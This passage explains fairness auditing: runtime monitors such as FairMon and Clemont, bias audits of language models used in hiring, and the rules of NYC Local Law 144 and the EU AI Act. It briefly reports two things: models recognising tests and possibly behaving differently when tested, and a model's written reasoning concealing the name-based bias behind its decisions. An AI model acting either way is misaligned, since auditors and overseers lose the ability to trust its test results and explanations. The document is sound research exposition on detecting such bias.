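In 2026, Baumeister and colleagues then built FairMon, a tool for human oversight, on top of RTLola. An auditor can write a condition such as "the difference between the two groups' acceptance rates exceeds 0.1" in one line. For the Compas data, the check on reoffenders with high-risk scores takes 13 lines instead of 30. FairMon plots each group's rates over time and marks every violation with a red bar.

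They also connected FairMon to a public database. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, very large online platforms must give a statement of reasons for every moderation decision and disclose whether software made it. These statements go into the database, so an outsider can monitor a platform without its cooperation. Instagram alone reports about 5.5 million decisions a day, so FairMon has filters to avoid downloading them all.

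FairMon compared how often the Google Play Store automatically moderated content in different languages during December 2025. The daily share of automated decisions stayed above 90% for Italian and English. For German, it varied widely and often fell below 80%, but came close to 100% on weekends. Baumeister and colleagues suggest that some languages may have too few fluent moderators, and that the platform may rely too much on software for those languages. The weekend pattern fits a staffing explanation, since people who review German content may not work on Sundays.

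The gap doesn't by itself show that Google treated speakers of any language unfairly. It isn't clear who would be worse off, because a human moderator may understand a German text better than software does but may also take longer. To find out, an auditor would need to know how often human and automated decisions were each wrong, which a count of automated decisions doesn't include.

The content may also differ between languages. Suppose that software handles 98% of spam and 40% of legal complaints in every language. If spam makes up 90% of the Italian cases and 65% of the German ones, and the rest are legal complaints, software would handle 92% of the Italian cases and 78% of the German ones. The whole gap would come from the mix of cases, because Google would be treating the same kind of case the same way in both languages.

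This is an instance of Simpson's paradox. Baumeister and colleagues describe the same effect in university admissions, where men and women apply to different departments and the whole university seems unfair although each department is fair. RTLola can address this by comparing people within each department, or decisions within each kind of content. But somebody has to decide beforehand which differences are legitimate. If Unica compared applicants only within each university, she would remove the difference that revealed the problem in Alexa's case.

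A large gap in a monitor's totals is a reason to look at individual cases. Clemont's alarms identify those cases, but without a protected attribute they show only that two similar people got different results, not why.

### Personal data, missing attributes and late outcomes

Clemont works only if somebody keeps the full record of everyone the system has scored. For admissions, that means a growing file of grades, test results and scores, including those of people the university rejected years ago. In the earlier example, if the university deletes the records after each round, the chance of finding a close neighbour stays at 0.4% instead of rising to 4% after ten years. Replacing names with numbers would reduce the privacy risk, but the monitor still needs the grades and test results to calculate distances, and an unusual combination of those can identify a person.

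As a compromise, the university could use Clemont's boxes and store only each applicant's box and score. Two people in the same box are always similar, so every alarm would still be justified, but the monitor would miss similar pairs separated by a boundary. People with unusual records would often be alone in their box, so the risk of identifying them would remain.

Group monitors can delete each record immediately, but they first need the person's group membership, which is often more sensitive than a grade. Baumeister and colleagues leave formal privacy guarantees for the people in FairMon's data to future work.

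Often nobody has recorded which group each person belongs to. The admissions program doesn't take sex or race as an input, so its log contains neither. The university could guess each applicant's sex from their first name, but wrong guesses would put some people in the wrong group and make the groups look more alike. If the groups are equally large, 80% of the guesses are right in each, and the mistakes are unrelated to the decisions, a true gap of 10 points will appear as 6. A monitor with a threshold of 8 points would miss it. Asking applicants directly would be more accurate, but those who expect discrimination may be the least willing to answer.

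Many fairness measures also depend on what happens after the decision. In *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties*, Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues monitor a bank whose loans change its customers' credit scores. Repaying a loan might add one point to a customer's score and defaulting subtract one, so each outcome moves the average score in a group of N people by 1/N. If members of the poorer of two groups default more often, their average score will fall further behind, even if the bank seems fair because it approves the same share of creditworthy people in each group. The monitor tracks the gap between the two averages after every loan.

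The monitor has to observe each customer's group and score, the bank's decision, and whether the customer repays. Henzinger and colleagues assume for simplicity that repayment happens at the same time as the decision, but acknowledge that it may come later in practice. With a five-year loan, the monitor's results could describe a lending policy that the bank has already replaced.

Some outcomes are never observed, such as whether a customer the bank rejected would have repaid. Cano and colleagues note that the classical theory assumes the outcome is always observed, whatever the decision. Without the missing outcomes, a monitor can't identify which rejected customers were creditworthy, so it can't compare how the bank treats creditworthy people in each group. The bank could find out by lending to a few rejected customers at random, but it would have to accept some losses.

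*FairCanary* (Ghosh, Shanbhag and Wilson, 2022) measures bias without outcomes, which may be unavailable while the system is running. Demographic parity doesn't require them either. A monitor that uses such a measure can raise an alarm in its first month instead of its third year. But if a program turns down many good applicants from one group and accepts as many weak ones from that group, the groups' selection rates can still be equal, and the monitor won't detect the errors.

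## Audits of language models with invented and real text

A monitor that compares applicants with each other needs some applicants with similar inputs. Hardly any two essays or CVs are similar, and there is no agreed way to measure how much they differ. Researchers therefore usually return to synthetic inputs to audit language models.

### Why auditors change only a few words

Even a 500-character statement can take more forms than any auditor could test, and a model that screens job applicants receives much more text. Its *prompt*, the whole text it responds to, may contain a CV, a job description, facts about the company, instructions and the required answer format. With ten versions of each of the last four, a single CV could appear in 10,000 different prompts. Karvonen and Marks (2025) call this a "combinatorial explosion" in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via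 Interpretability*. Language models are also far too large for formal verifiers to check.

Auditors avoid most of the problem by taking a limited number of texts, changing the words that indicate a person's race or sex, and comparing the model's answers. This method applies to text the same attribute flip that test generators use on tables of data. The original texts may be templates with blanks, cases that another language model wrote, or real documents. The findings apply to those texts in those prompts and may not hold for others.

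### Correspondence studies

The method comes from *correspondence studies*, which social scientists have used for at least fifty years. Researchers send employers matched fictitious applications and count the replies. In the best-known study, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago, and applications with typically White names got 50% more callbacks than those with typically Black names. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, put that difference at about 3.2 percentage points. They also cite a larger study by Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), who sent about 83,000 applications to 108 Fortune 500 companies and found a gap of 1.6 points.

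Researchers can send a model the same CV twice under different names, which would make an employer suspicious. If each query starts afresh, the first copy can't affect the model's answer to the second. But audits of models are usually less realistic than audits of employers. Bertrand and Mullainathan invented the applicants, while the employers, jobs and decisions were real. Researchers who audit a model usually also choose the job, the instructions and the form of the answer, and no employer acts on the result.

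### Questions written by a model

Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, invented everything. They worked at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and wanted to anticipate uses that did not exist yet. They also thought that studying many real uses would take too many resources and raise privacy problems. Their procedure had five steps:

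1. A language model proposed 96 kinds of decision, such as whether to grant a loan or a visa.
2. It wrote a short question about each, with blanks for the person's age, race and gender. The answer "yes" had to be good for the person.
3. The researchers checked the questions and kept 70.
4. They filled the blanks with every combination of nine ages, three genders and five races, which gave 9,450 prompts. In a second version, names indicated race and gender instead.
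5. They recorded the probability that Claude 2.0 would answer "yes".

They measured differences in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), compared with a 60-year-old white man. A difference of 1 would raise a probability of 50% to 73%. Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and every non-white group, and was less favourable to people over 60. Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024), in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, read the advantage for women as about 0.3, enough to raise 50% to 57%. When names replaced the explicit labels, the effects of race were much smaller, and the effect for Black people was no longer statistically significant. Telling the model that discrimination was illegal, or asking it to consider how to avoid discrimination, greatly reduced the differences.

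Raters gave the questions an average quality score of 4.76 out of 5. They judged whether a question was sensible and well written, which does not show that anyone would put it to a model. Some of the people in the prompts are also implausible. Tamkin and colleagues discarded questions about children to avoid creating "a 90-year-old child", but they used every age, up to 100, in every remaining question, including one about approving somebody's enlistment. If the model turns down a 100-year-old recruit, the score for older people falls, although nobody is harmed and the answer is probably right.

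### Invented applicants for real jobs

Claude 2.0 is now several generations old. Gao and colleagues compared 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026, using 6,006 real US job advertisements. For each advertisement, they made four pairs of applicants. The applicants in each pair had the same education, employment history, age and sex, and differed only in name, one typically Black and the other typically White. The models had to answer "yes" or "no" to whether each applicant should get a phone interview.

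The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo, favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four had no clear gap. OpenAI's models favoured White names in 2023 and Black names, by 0.61 points, in 2024, and GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no clear gap. In a similar test of sex, only GPT-3.5-turbo significantly favoured men, and ten of the other 12 models favoured women. Gao and colleagues suspect that developers' later training against bias changed the direction of the gap.

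The gap in interview rates between White and Black names understates how often a name changed the answer. GPT-3.5-turbo gave different answers for 1,396 of the 24,024 pairs, or 5.8%. Only the White name got the interview in 953 of these pairs and only the Black name in 443, so the gap is 510 pairs, or 2.12%. For Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, the answers differed in 15% of pairs, five times its gap of 3 points. If the name stands for race, every pair with different answers is discriminatory.

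When an auditor changes the name on a CV to suggest a different race, some of the resulting changes in a model's answers may have nothing to do with race, because a model can also react to a particular name. The auditor could estimate how many by replacing one White name with another on the same CV and counting how often the answer changes.

### Real applications with new names

Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, started with 1,373 real applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district, which they obtained through a public records request. They used the 801 that included both a CV and recorded interview answers, and transcribed the recordings. A model then rated each applicant from 1 ("definitely do not hire") to 5 ("definitely hire"). This use of a model was hypothetical because, as far as the researchers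 knew, the district did not use algorithms to evaluate applicants.

The researchers first gave GPT-3.5 the original applications. Women got the top rating more often than men, and Black and Hispanic applicants got it more often than White applicants. When the researchers also counted ratings of 4, White applicants did better than the other two groups. All these differences were uncertain, and the researchers could not tell from them whether the model was biased or the groups differed in their qualifications.

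To separate these explanations, the researchers made eight versions of every application, one for each combination of four races and two sexes. All eight had the same qualifications, so any consistent difference in their ratings had to come from the changes in race or sex. The later version of the study, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), reports that the models slightly favoured women and non-White candidates. According to its supplemental material, which covers 11 models, these differences would change hiring rates by a few percentage points. GPT-3.5 showed the same pattern when the researchers added a reminder about discrimination rules, and when they replaced the racially diverse Texas district with a mostly White one in West Virginia.

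### What else changes with a name

Changing only the name can produce contradictions like the "female husband" in the Adult data, so Gaebler and colleagues also changed titles and pronouns. They replaced mentions of a husband or wife, motherhood or fatherhood, and ethnic background with placeholders. A women's college or a historically Black one would not suit every name, so they replaced all colleges with one of three large, diverse universities in Texas. The new college could contradict the places where an applicant had worked as a student, so they removed those places. Each change made the application more consistent but less like the one originally submitted.

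Lukk (2026), in *FairFund-Bench*, wrote 75 templates by hand for a test about requests for financial help, rather than editing real documents. Real crowdfunding appeals differ in length, complexity and urgency, and nobody publishes matched sets of them. Standardizing them would have required so much rewriting that the researcher's own choices could have influenced the results. Before writing the templates, Lukk studied 1.3 million real campaigns to learn what people ask for and how long their appeals are.

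Gaebler and colleagues could predict the original applicants' race and sex about as well from files without names, pronouns, titles and colleges as from the full files. A Black woman's application may therefore still read like hers after it is given a White man's name. If a model marked down her way of writing, all eight versions of her file would lose points, and comparing them would not reveal the penalty. Gaebler and colleagues call the method conservative because a system that deleted every name before rating the applicants would pass, even though the rest of the text could still affect how it rated each group.

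*Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), a study in Singapore, tested 18 models on CVs that a language model had written without names. The models could infer ethnicity from the languages a person spoke, and sex from hobbies and activities. CVs with cues for Chinese or Caucasian men did better than those with cues for Malay or Indian women. The American audits of recent models mostly found differences in the opposite direction, so a result for names in one country may not hold for other cues elsewhere.

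Names also signal more than race and sex. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, acknowledge that names suggest social class, which their audit can't separate from race. Eloundou and colleagues add that names can suggest religion, nationality and age. Gaebler and colleagues found that their choice of names had little effect beyond the race and sex the names indicated. But if the typical names for one racial group also suggest poverty, an effect of poverty would appear in their results as an effect of race.

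In one example from *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), the model Nemotron gave the same orthopaedic surgeon's CV a median score of 78 with a Hispanic man's name and 85 with a South Asian woman's. Race and sex both changed, so this comparison can't show which mattered. An auditor would also need scores for a Hispanic woman's name and a South Asian man's.

### Adding a real employer to the prompt

Most of these audits used short, neutral instructions. Karvonen and Marks kept the applicants the same and made the rest of the prompt more realistic. They changed the names and pronouns on 111 real CVs from people in information technology to indicate Black or White men or women, then asked the model whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt contained one of four instructions against bias, and they averaged the results over all four.

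The simple prompts followed earlier audits. The realistic ones added a company's name, the job's location, and a description of the company's culture from its public careers page. Some also said that the company would accept only candidates in the top 10%. These are some of the gaps in interview rates, all in favour of Black candidates:

| Models | Prompt | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral Small 24B | Simple | 2 points |
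| Mistral Small 24B | With details about Meta | 11 points |
| GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Simple, yes-or-no answer | Near zero |
| GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash | With details about Meta, yes-or-no answer | 6 to 9 points |
| GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash | With details about Meta, brief reasoning before the answer | None measurable |

The gap returned when the models reasoned first but had to be selective. For that test, Karvonen and Marks used Claude 3.5 Sonnet because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone. The largest average gap in any setting was about 12 points, though the gap reached 15 points for single combinations of model, prompt and anti-bias instruction. Women had a similar but generally smaller advantage over men. The direction was the same with details about General Motors and Palantir. Removing the passages about diversity from Meta's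 page made little difference.

The models' explanations did not reveal the bias. In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet gave 63 of the CVs different decisions depending on the candidate's race or sex, but never mentioned either in its written reasoning. For example, it accepted a CV under the name Tamika Williams and rejected the same CV under the name Todd Baker. It cited the candidate's long military and government career in both explanations, but concluded that Williams's skills were transferable and that Baker might not be in the top tier. Each explanation is believable by itself, so somebody who checked only Baker's rejection would probably find nothing wrong.

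Part of the increase in bias may come from a stricter standard. Mistral accepted 87% of candidates with the simple prompt and 40% with the realistic one. When a model accepts nearly everybody, few candidates are close to the borderline, so a name rarely decides the outcome. If a name shifts the log-odds by the same amount in both settings, a shift that produces an 11-point gap at a 40% acceptance rate would produce a gap of about 5 points at 87%. The gap with the simple prompt was only 2 points, so the stricter standard can explain some of the increase but probably not all of it. An auditor can reduce this problem by setting the test's acceptance rate close to the employer's.

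The experiment covered one occupation, two races and two sexes, and most of its prompts had no detailed job description. It shows that a good result with a simple prompt does not always hold with a realistic one, but it does not measure how large the bias is at any particular company.

### Changing the model instead of the prompt

Since nobody can test every prompt, Karvonen and Marks also tried to remove information about race and sex inside the model. This requires white-box access. A language model represents text as vectors, which are long lists of numbers. The researchers averaged the vectors for Black and for White people, and found the direction u in which the averages differed. They then changed each vector v to

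v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

where u has length 1 and b is halfway between the two groups' average positions along u. For example, if v is (3, 5), u is (1, 0) and b is 1, the new vector is (1, 5). Every vector ends up at the same position along u, while the rest of it stays the same. They made a similar correction for sex.

In the four open models tested, this reduced the gap to below 2.5 points in every setting and usually below 1. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 percentage points. The directions came from Tamkin and colleagues' invented questions, yet the correction worked on real CVs. Invented text can therefore help to repair a model even if the text is too simple to reveal the bias. The evidence comes from a limited set of prompts, so it does not guarantee fairness on other prompts.

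### Newer models and other formats

Other studies have also found that language models often favour women. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) cites JobFair, an earlier test with real anonymised CVs, in which seven of ten models were biased against men in at least one industry. Software that searches CVs by their similarity to a text may behave differently. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites an audit by Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in which such software favoured White names in 85% of comparisons.

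Vohra and Ravikiran found much smaller effects with newer models. They sent 40,726 requests to five models: Kimi K3, Qwen3.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. The requests used 12 invented profiles each for hiring, lending and medical triage, with 40 different names. None of the 36 planned comparisons showed a significant difference between groups after correction for multiple comparisons. The models shortlisted 56% of job applicants, which left room for a large gap, but the measured gap was only 0.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval that included zero.

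Vohra and Ravikiran used short prompts without a company description and switched off the models' reasoning where they could. Their results therefore don't refute Karvonen and Marks, who also found little bias with simple prompts. Running the newer models with the details about Meta or General Motors would be a more direct check.

The value of a "no bias" result also depends on whether the audit could have detected bias. Vohra and Ravikiran tested their audit by adding known biases to some of the rankings. When they added a difference of 0.50 places, their method measured 0.48. When they added 0.10, it measured 0.08, but the margin of error included zero, so the audit could miss small biases.

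Results may also depend on whether models rate requests or rank them. Lukk gave 14 models requests for financial help that carried White, Black, Hispanic or Asian names. When the models rated one request at a time on a scale from 1 to 5, all three minorities scored slightly higher than White people, with Black people 0.09 points higher. When the models ranked several requests together, Asian people came 0.067 places lower than White people, and there was no clear difference between Black and White people. An auditor could therefore have concluded that the models favoured minorities or that they penalised some, depending on the format used.

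Vohra and Ravikiran did not find this reversal in hiring, lending or triage. The advantage for Black people in the ratings was about half as large as in Lukk's study and not significant after correction. They could rule out a ranking penalty of 0.067 places or more in hiring, but their estimates for lending and triage were too imprecise to do so. The order of the list had a clearer effect, with the first candidate ranked 0.11 places higher on average. An auditor who always listed the White candidate first could mistake this effect for racial bias.

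They nearly made a similar mistake in a check with reworded instructions. Black candidates seemed to score 0.32 points lower than White ones, but the Black names happened to be on weaker applications. When they compared scores for the same applications, the effect of the rewording fell to 0.01 points.

### When a test looks like a test

Vohra and Ravikiran report that models can sometimes distinguish a test from real use. A good result in an obviously artificial audit therefore may not show how a model treats real people.

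A possible example comes from Lukk, who asked the models to divide $10,000 among several people. When the requests differed only in names associated with different races, nearly all the models gave everybody the same amount, and the average gap between White people and the other groups was $36. When the requests also described different situations, the gap rose to $121. Lukk balanced the situations across the groups, so the situations can't explain the larger gap.

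The models may have divided the money equally because they recognised a test, or because equal shares are correct for people with identical requests. Vohra and Ravikiran found that models gave equal ranks to candidates who differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, just as they did when only race differed. But the models usually identified those comparisons as tests too, so the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

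In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, Gao and Kreiss (2025) found that minor changes to the wording of earlier tests often altered or even reversed the measured bias. They recommend tests that do not look like tests to a model. An auditor can follow this recommendation more closely by using messages that people really sent.

### Replaying real conversations

Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI, the company that runs ChatGPT, studied fairness to the chatbot's users rather than to people it evaluates. ChatGPT can store a user's name, and at the time it had access to the name in about 15% of a user's chats. The researchers took real first messages from subscribers, mostly from late 2023, and had six models answer each message under different names. Each input was therefore an actual message with a synthetic name.

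One of the six models, GPT-4o, also compared the answers and judged whether giving one to a woman and the other to a man would reflect a harmful stereotype. Chatbots can give different answers to the same message by chance, so the researchers subtracted the rate of reversed stereotypes:

net rate = rate of harmful stereotypes − rate of reversed ones

One example is a request for 5 simple projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. If women and men each get the education answer half the time, the woman gets education and the man gets engineering in 25% of pairs, and the reverse happens in another 25%, so the net rate is zero. If women get the education answer 60% of the time and men 40%, the two rates are 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% and 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%, and the net rate is 20%. In the real test, changing "5" to "some" in the request eliminated the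 difference between the names.

In a random sample of chats, the net rate for gender was below 0.1% for the five newer models. The highest rates were in open-ended tasks such as writing a story, where GPT-3.5-turbo exceeded 2% and the others stayed below 1%. The researchers also tested versions of four models from before the last stage of training, and those versions had rates 3 to 12 times higher. All of these models are now old, so the method is more useful than the figures.

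The study covered 1.1 million messages, with up to 20,000 from each of 66 tasks so that there were enough cases to study rare tasks. The researchers found the much higher rate for stories only because they examined tasks separately. They used a separate random sample of all chats to estimate the overall rate, which would otherwise have depended on how many messages they had chosen from each task.

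Using real messages still leaves much of a conversation untested. Eloundou and colleagues could replay only the first message, because a different reply might have led the user to write something else next. They also tested the same messages under every name, although women and men may ask about different things or write differently. If a model gave worse answers to messages in a certain style, it would do so under every name, and this test would not detect it. They also filtered out messages that implied the user's gender or race, which would have given a model the most information to react to.

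GPT-4o's judgements are less reliable for race than for gender. Its ratings of gender stereotypes correlated at 0.86 with human ratings, but the correlation was only 0.34 for comparisons between Hispanic and White users. The low rates of racial stereotypes based on its ratings are therefore weaker evidence.

Outside auditors can't repeat the study with OpenAI's private chats, but they could use LMSYS and WildChat, two public collections of real conversations, and add names with the instructions that Eloundou and colleagues published. They would learn how a model responds to the people whose conversations are in those collections, who may ask for different things than ChatGPT's subscribers do.

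## Bias audits required by law and the data they may use

Researchers can choose their own test inputs, but the law may limit which inputs auditors can use. New York City requires auditors of hiring software to use records of real decisions if there are enough of them. The European Union's AI Act sets different duties before and after a system's launch, but its rules for high-risk systems, such as hiring and admissions software, don't apply until December 2027.

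### Local Law 144

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* forbids employers and employment agencies to screen people with an automated tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and every day of unlawful use is a separate violation. The law took effect in July 2023.

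Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* interprets the law as concerning how these tools treat the "actual population of job seekers". The rules on data largely fit that reading. The department's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) distinguishes *historical data*, which employers collect while using the tool on real candidates, from *test data*, which is any other data. Historical data therefore consists of actual inputs and their outputs. Test data can be synthetic, or it can be real CVs that no employer ever ran through the tool.

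An audit must use historical data, with these exceptions:

| Employer's situation | Other employers' records | Test data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Has never used the tool | Allowed | Allowed |
| Has used it, but has too few records for a statistically significant audit | Allowed if the employer adds its own | Allowed |
| Has enough records of its own | Allowed if the employer adds its own | Not allowed |

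The rule doesn't set the number of records an audit needs to be statistically significant. An employer that relies on test data must explain why it didn't use historical data and how it obtained or generated the test data. Every summary must also give the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, the results for each group, and the number of people whose group is unknown.

### Impact ratios

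For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate and its *impact ratio*:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

The auditor does this for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. Local Law 144 doesn't cover university admissions, but the same calculation works for Unica's program, which selects 25% of women and 31% of men. The impact ratio for women is 0.25 / 0.31 = 0.81.

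The city sets no minimum ratio. Auditors often compare the ratio with 0.8 because of the *four-fifths rule*, under which US federal agencies generally treat a lower ratio as evidence of adverse impact. It is a rule of thumb, not the legal standard for discrimination. Unica's program narrowly passes, but it fails a demographic parity test with a tolerance of 5 percentage points because its rates differ by 6 points. Rates of 85% and 91% would have the same gap but a ratio of 0.93.

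For a tool that gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. This can hide a disparity at the employer's cut-off. Suppose half of the women and half of the men score above the median, but only 8% of the women and 12% of the men score high enough for an interview. The published ratio would be 1.00, while the ratio for interviews would be 0.67.

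### Small groups and unknown groups

Selecting one more person from a small group can raise the group's ratio above 0.8. In an invented example in the city's rule, a tool selects seven of 17 Native American women, which gives them a ratio of 0.79. If it had selected eight, the ratio would have been 0.90. An auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. These women make up 0.7%, so the auditor could omit their ratio, the only one in the example below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. The summary would still have to justify the omission and give the group's size and selection rate, from which a reader could work out the ratio.

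A small group can also affect every other group's ratio. In the rule's second example, three of four Pacific Islander men score above the median, which ties them with Hispanic men for the highest rate, 75%. If the fourth had also scored above it, their rate would have been 100%, and every other group's ratio would have fallen by about a quarter. These four men are 2.4% of the sample, so the auditor couldn't leave them out.

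Missing information can matter even more. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, calculate how far a ratio could move if every applicant of unknown race or sex belonged to one group. If a tool selected s of a group's n known members, and x applicants are unknown, the group's true selection rate lies between

s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x)

The first example in the city's rule includes 250 people whose sex or race is unknown. The table applies the formula to three groups, on the assumption that race is unknown for all 250. The comparison group, White applicants, stays at its reported rate of 51.7%.

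| Group | Selected | Reported ratio | If the unknown people are distributed like the known ones | If all of them belong to this group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asian | 302 of 616 | 0.95 | 0.86 to 1.04 | 0.67 to 1.23 |
| Black | 170 of 390 | 0.84 | 0.77 to 0.94 | 0.51 to 1.27 |
| Native American | 18 of 41 | 0.85 | 0.77 to 0.95 | 0.12 to 1.78 |

The last column is an extreme case, since the unknown applicants are very unlikely to all belong to a single group. But even under the milder assumption, the ratios for Black and Native American applicants could be below 0.8.

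### What employers have published

The city keeps no public collection of the audits, so researchers have had to search employers' websites. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports one such search, which covered 267 employers and found 14 audit reports and 12 notices to candidates, according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*. Gerchick and colleagues instead give totals of 13 distinct reports and 13 notices for the same study.

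The missing reports don't prove that employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers judge for themselves whether their use of a tool meets this test. The researchers call the result "null compliance", because an outsider can't tell an employer that is exempt from one that is ignoring the law. They also suspect that employers are more likely to publish good results. A bad audit could help somebody sue, so a lawyer might advise that publishing nothing is less risky.

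Gerchick and colleagues searched for more than a year and found 44 reports containing 116 audits, from 31 organisations. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had a report. Historical data was used in 75% of the reports and test data in 16%. The researchers couldn't tell which kind of data the other 9% used.

Some of the test data had little to do with the tool. In at least one audit, a standard random-number function generated the applicants' scores, so the outputs were synthetic as well as the inputs, and the tool's own scoring played no part. With 1,000 imaginary applicants in each of two groups, random scores would give an impact ratio above 0.9 about 98% of the time, however biased the real tool was. Another report used test data in which every group had the same selection rate.

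Auditors who use historical data may pool records from several employers, which can hide a disparity at one of them. For example, if an employer selects 20% of 500 women and 30% of 500 men, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.67. If four other employers with the same numbers of applicants each select 30% of women and 30% of men, the pooled rates are 28% for women and 30% for men, and the first employer can publish a ratio of 0.93. Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on tools from the vendor HireVue seemed to include results from the same analyses.

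In *Null Compliance*, 96% of the impact ratios were above 0.8, while Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits. These figures are compatible because a full audit has up to 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race and 14 for the combinations. If 4% of ratios fell below 0.8 at random, about 61% of audits with 23 ratios would contain at least one below 0.8.

Information on race or sex was missing for some applicants in 83% of the audits. Where the number of these applicants was available, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 in the extreme case, and 28% if the unknown applicants were distributed like the known ones. Because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison, more than half of the audits contained a ratio above 1, which the city's definition rules out.

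### How the city enforces the law

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 hotline never reached the responsible department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting Group, which sells these bias audits and produced a fifth of the audit reports that Gerchick and colleagues found.

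The state auditors also repeated the department's review of 32 companies. They found at least 17 possible problems, where the department had found one. One company may account for several of these, so the share of companies at fault is unclear. All 32 came from researchers' lists of companies that had published audits, so neither review covered employers that had not published one.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why it receives so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate all the possible violations the state auditors had found. An employer that publishes no audit will therefore probably go unnoticed unless a candidate complains, and most candidates cannot tell whether the law covers the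 tool.

### Data before and after launch in the EU AI Act

The AI Act assigns duties to the *provider*, which develops a system, and the *deployer*, which uses it. A university that builds its own admissions program is both. These are the main provisions that affect which inputs somebody has to examine in a high-risk system:

| Stage | Article | Who | Duty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before launch | 9 | Provider | Test the system against measures and thresholds set in advance |
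| Before launch | 10 | Provider | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data for training and testing, and examine it for bias |
| In use | 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively |
| In use | 26 | Deployer | Appoint competent overseers, monitor the system and keep its logs |
| In use | 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its life |

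Before launch, a new system has no actual inputs to test on, so the Act requires test data that represents the people the system is meant for. Records of earlier applicants could meet this requirement, and so could good synthetic records. After launch, the monitoring duties apply to the system's real operation, but the Act doesn't require an admissions program's logs to contain each applicant's full record, which a monitor such as Clemont needs.

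None of the duties in the table applies yet. They were due to apply to hiring, credit and admissions systems in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for these systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. By October, the standards bodies had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems.

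Many systems may be exempt from the rules for longer. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the rules apply to a hiring tool on the market before December 2027 only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, whether or not they are modified.

### Sensitive data for detecting bias

To compare racial groups, an auditor needs to know people's race, and European data protection law restricts the use of such information. Article 4a of the EU AI Act, added by the 2026 amendment, allows providers of high-risk systems to use it where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The permission covers special categories of data, such as ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age aren't special categories, so an auditor can compare women with men under the ordinary data protection rules.

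The provider must first establish that it can't find and correct bias with other data, "including synthetic or anonymised data". It must then protect the data, restrict access to it, record why it was necessary, and delete it once the bias is corrected or the storage period ends. The amendment extends the permission to deployers and to providers of other AI systems, but doesn't require them to look for bias. The National Law Review reported that the EU's data protection bodies had asked lawmakers to keep the "strictly necessary" condition.

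New York accepts test data only when real records are insufficient, whereas Article 4a permits sensitive data only when synthetic and other data are insufficient. The rules have different aims, since Article 4a protects the people in the records and doesn't regulate audits as such. But a European provider with a plausible synthetic dataset might have to use it even if real records would give a more accurate result. It could justify using the real records by showing that the synthetic data produces wrong results for some groups, although it may need real data to find that out.

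Article 4a also forbids passing the sensitive data to other parties or letting them access it. Read literally, this would prevent an independent auditor from seeing the records, unless the auditor counts as working on the provider's behalf.

### Whether the Act requires a monitor

Biewer and colleagues wrote in 2023, when the Act was still a proposal, that human oversight of high-risk systems has to be effective. If Unica can't tell whether a score is unfair, she can't correct it, so her oversight is not effective. They conclude that the law requires a monitor if she has no other way to tell.

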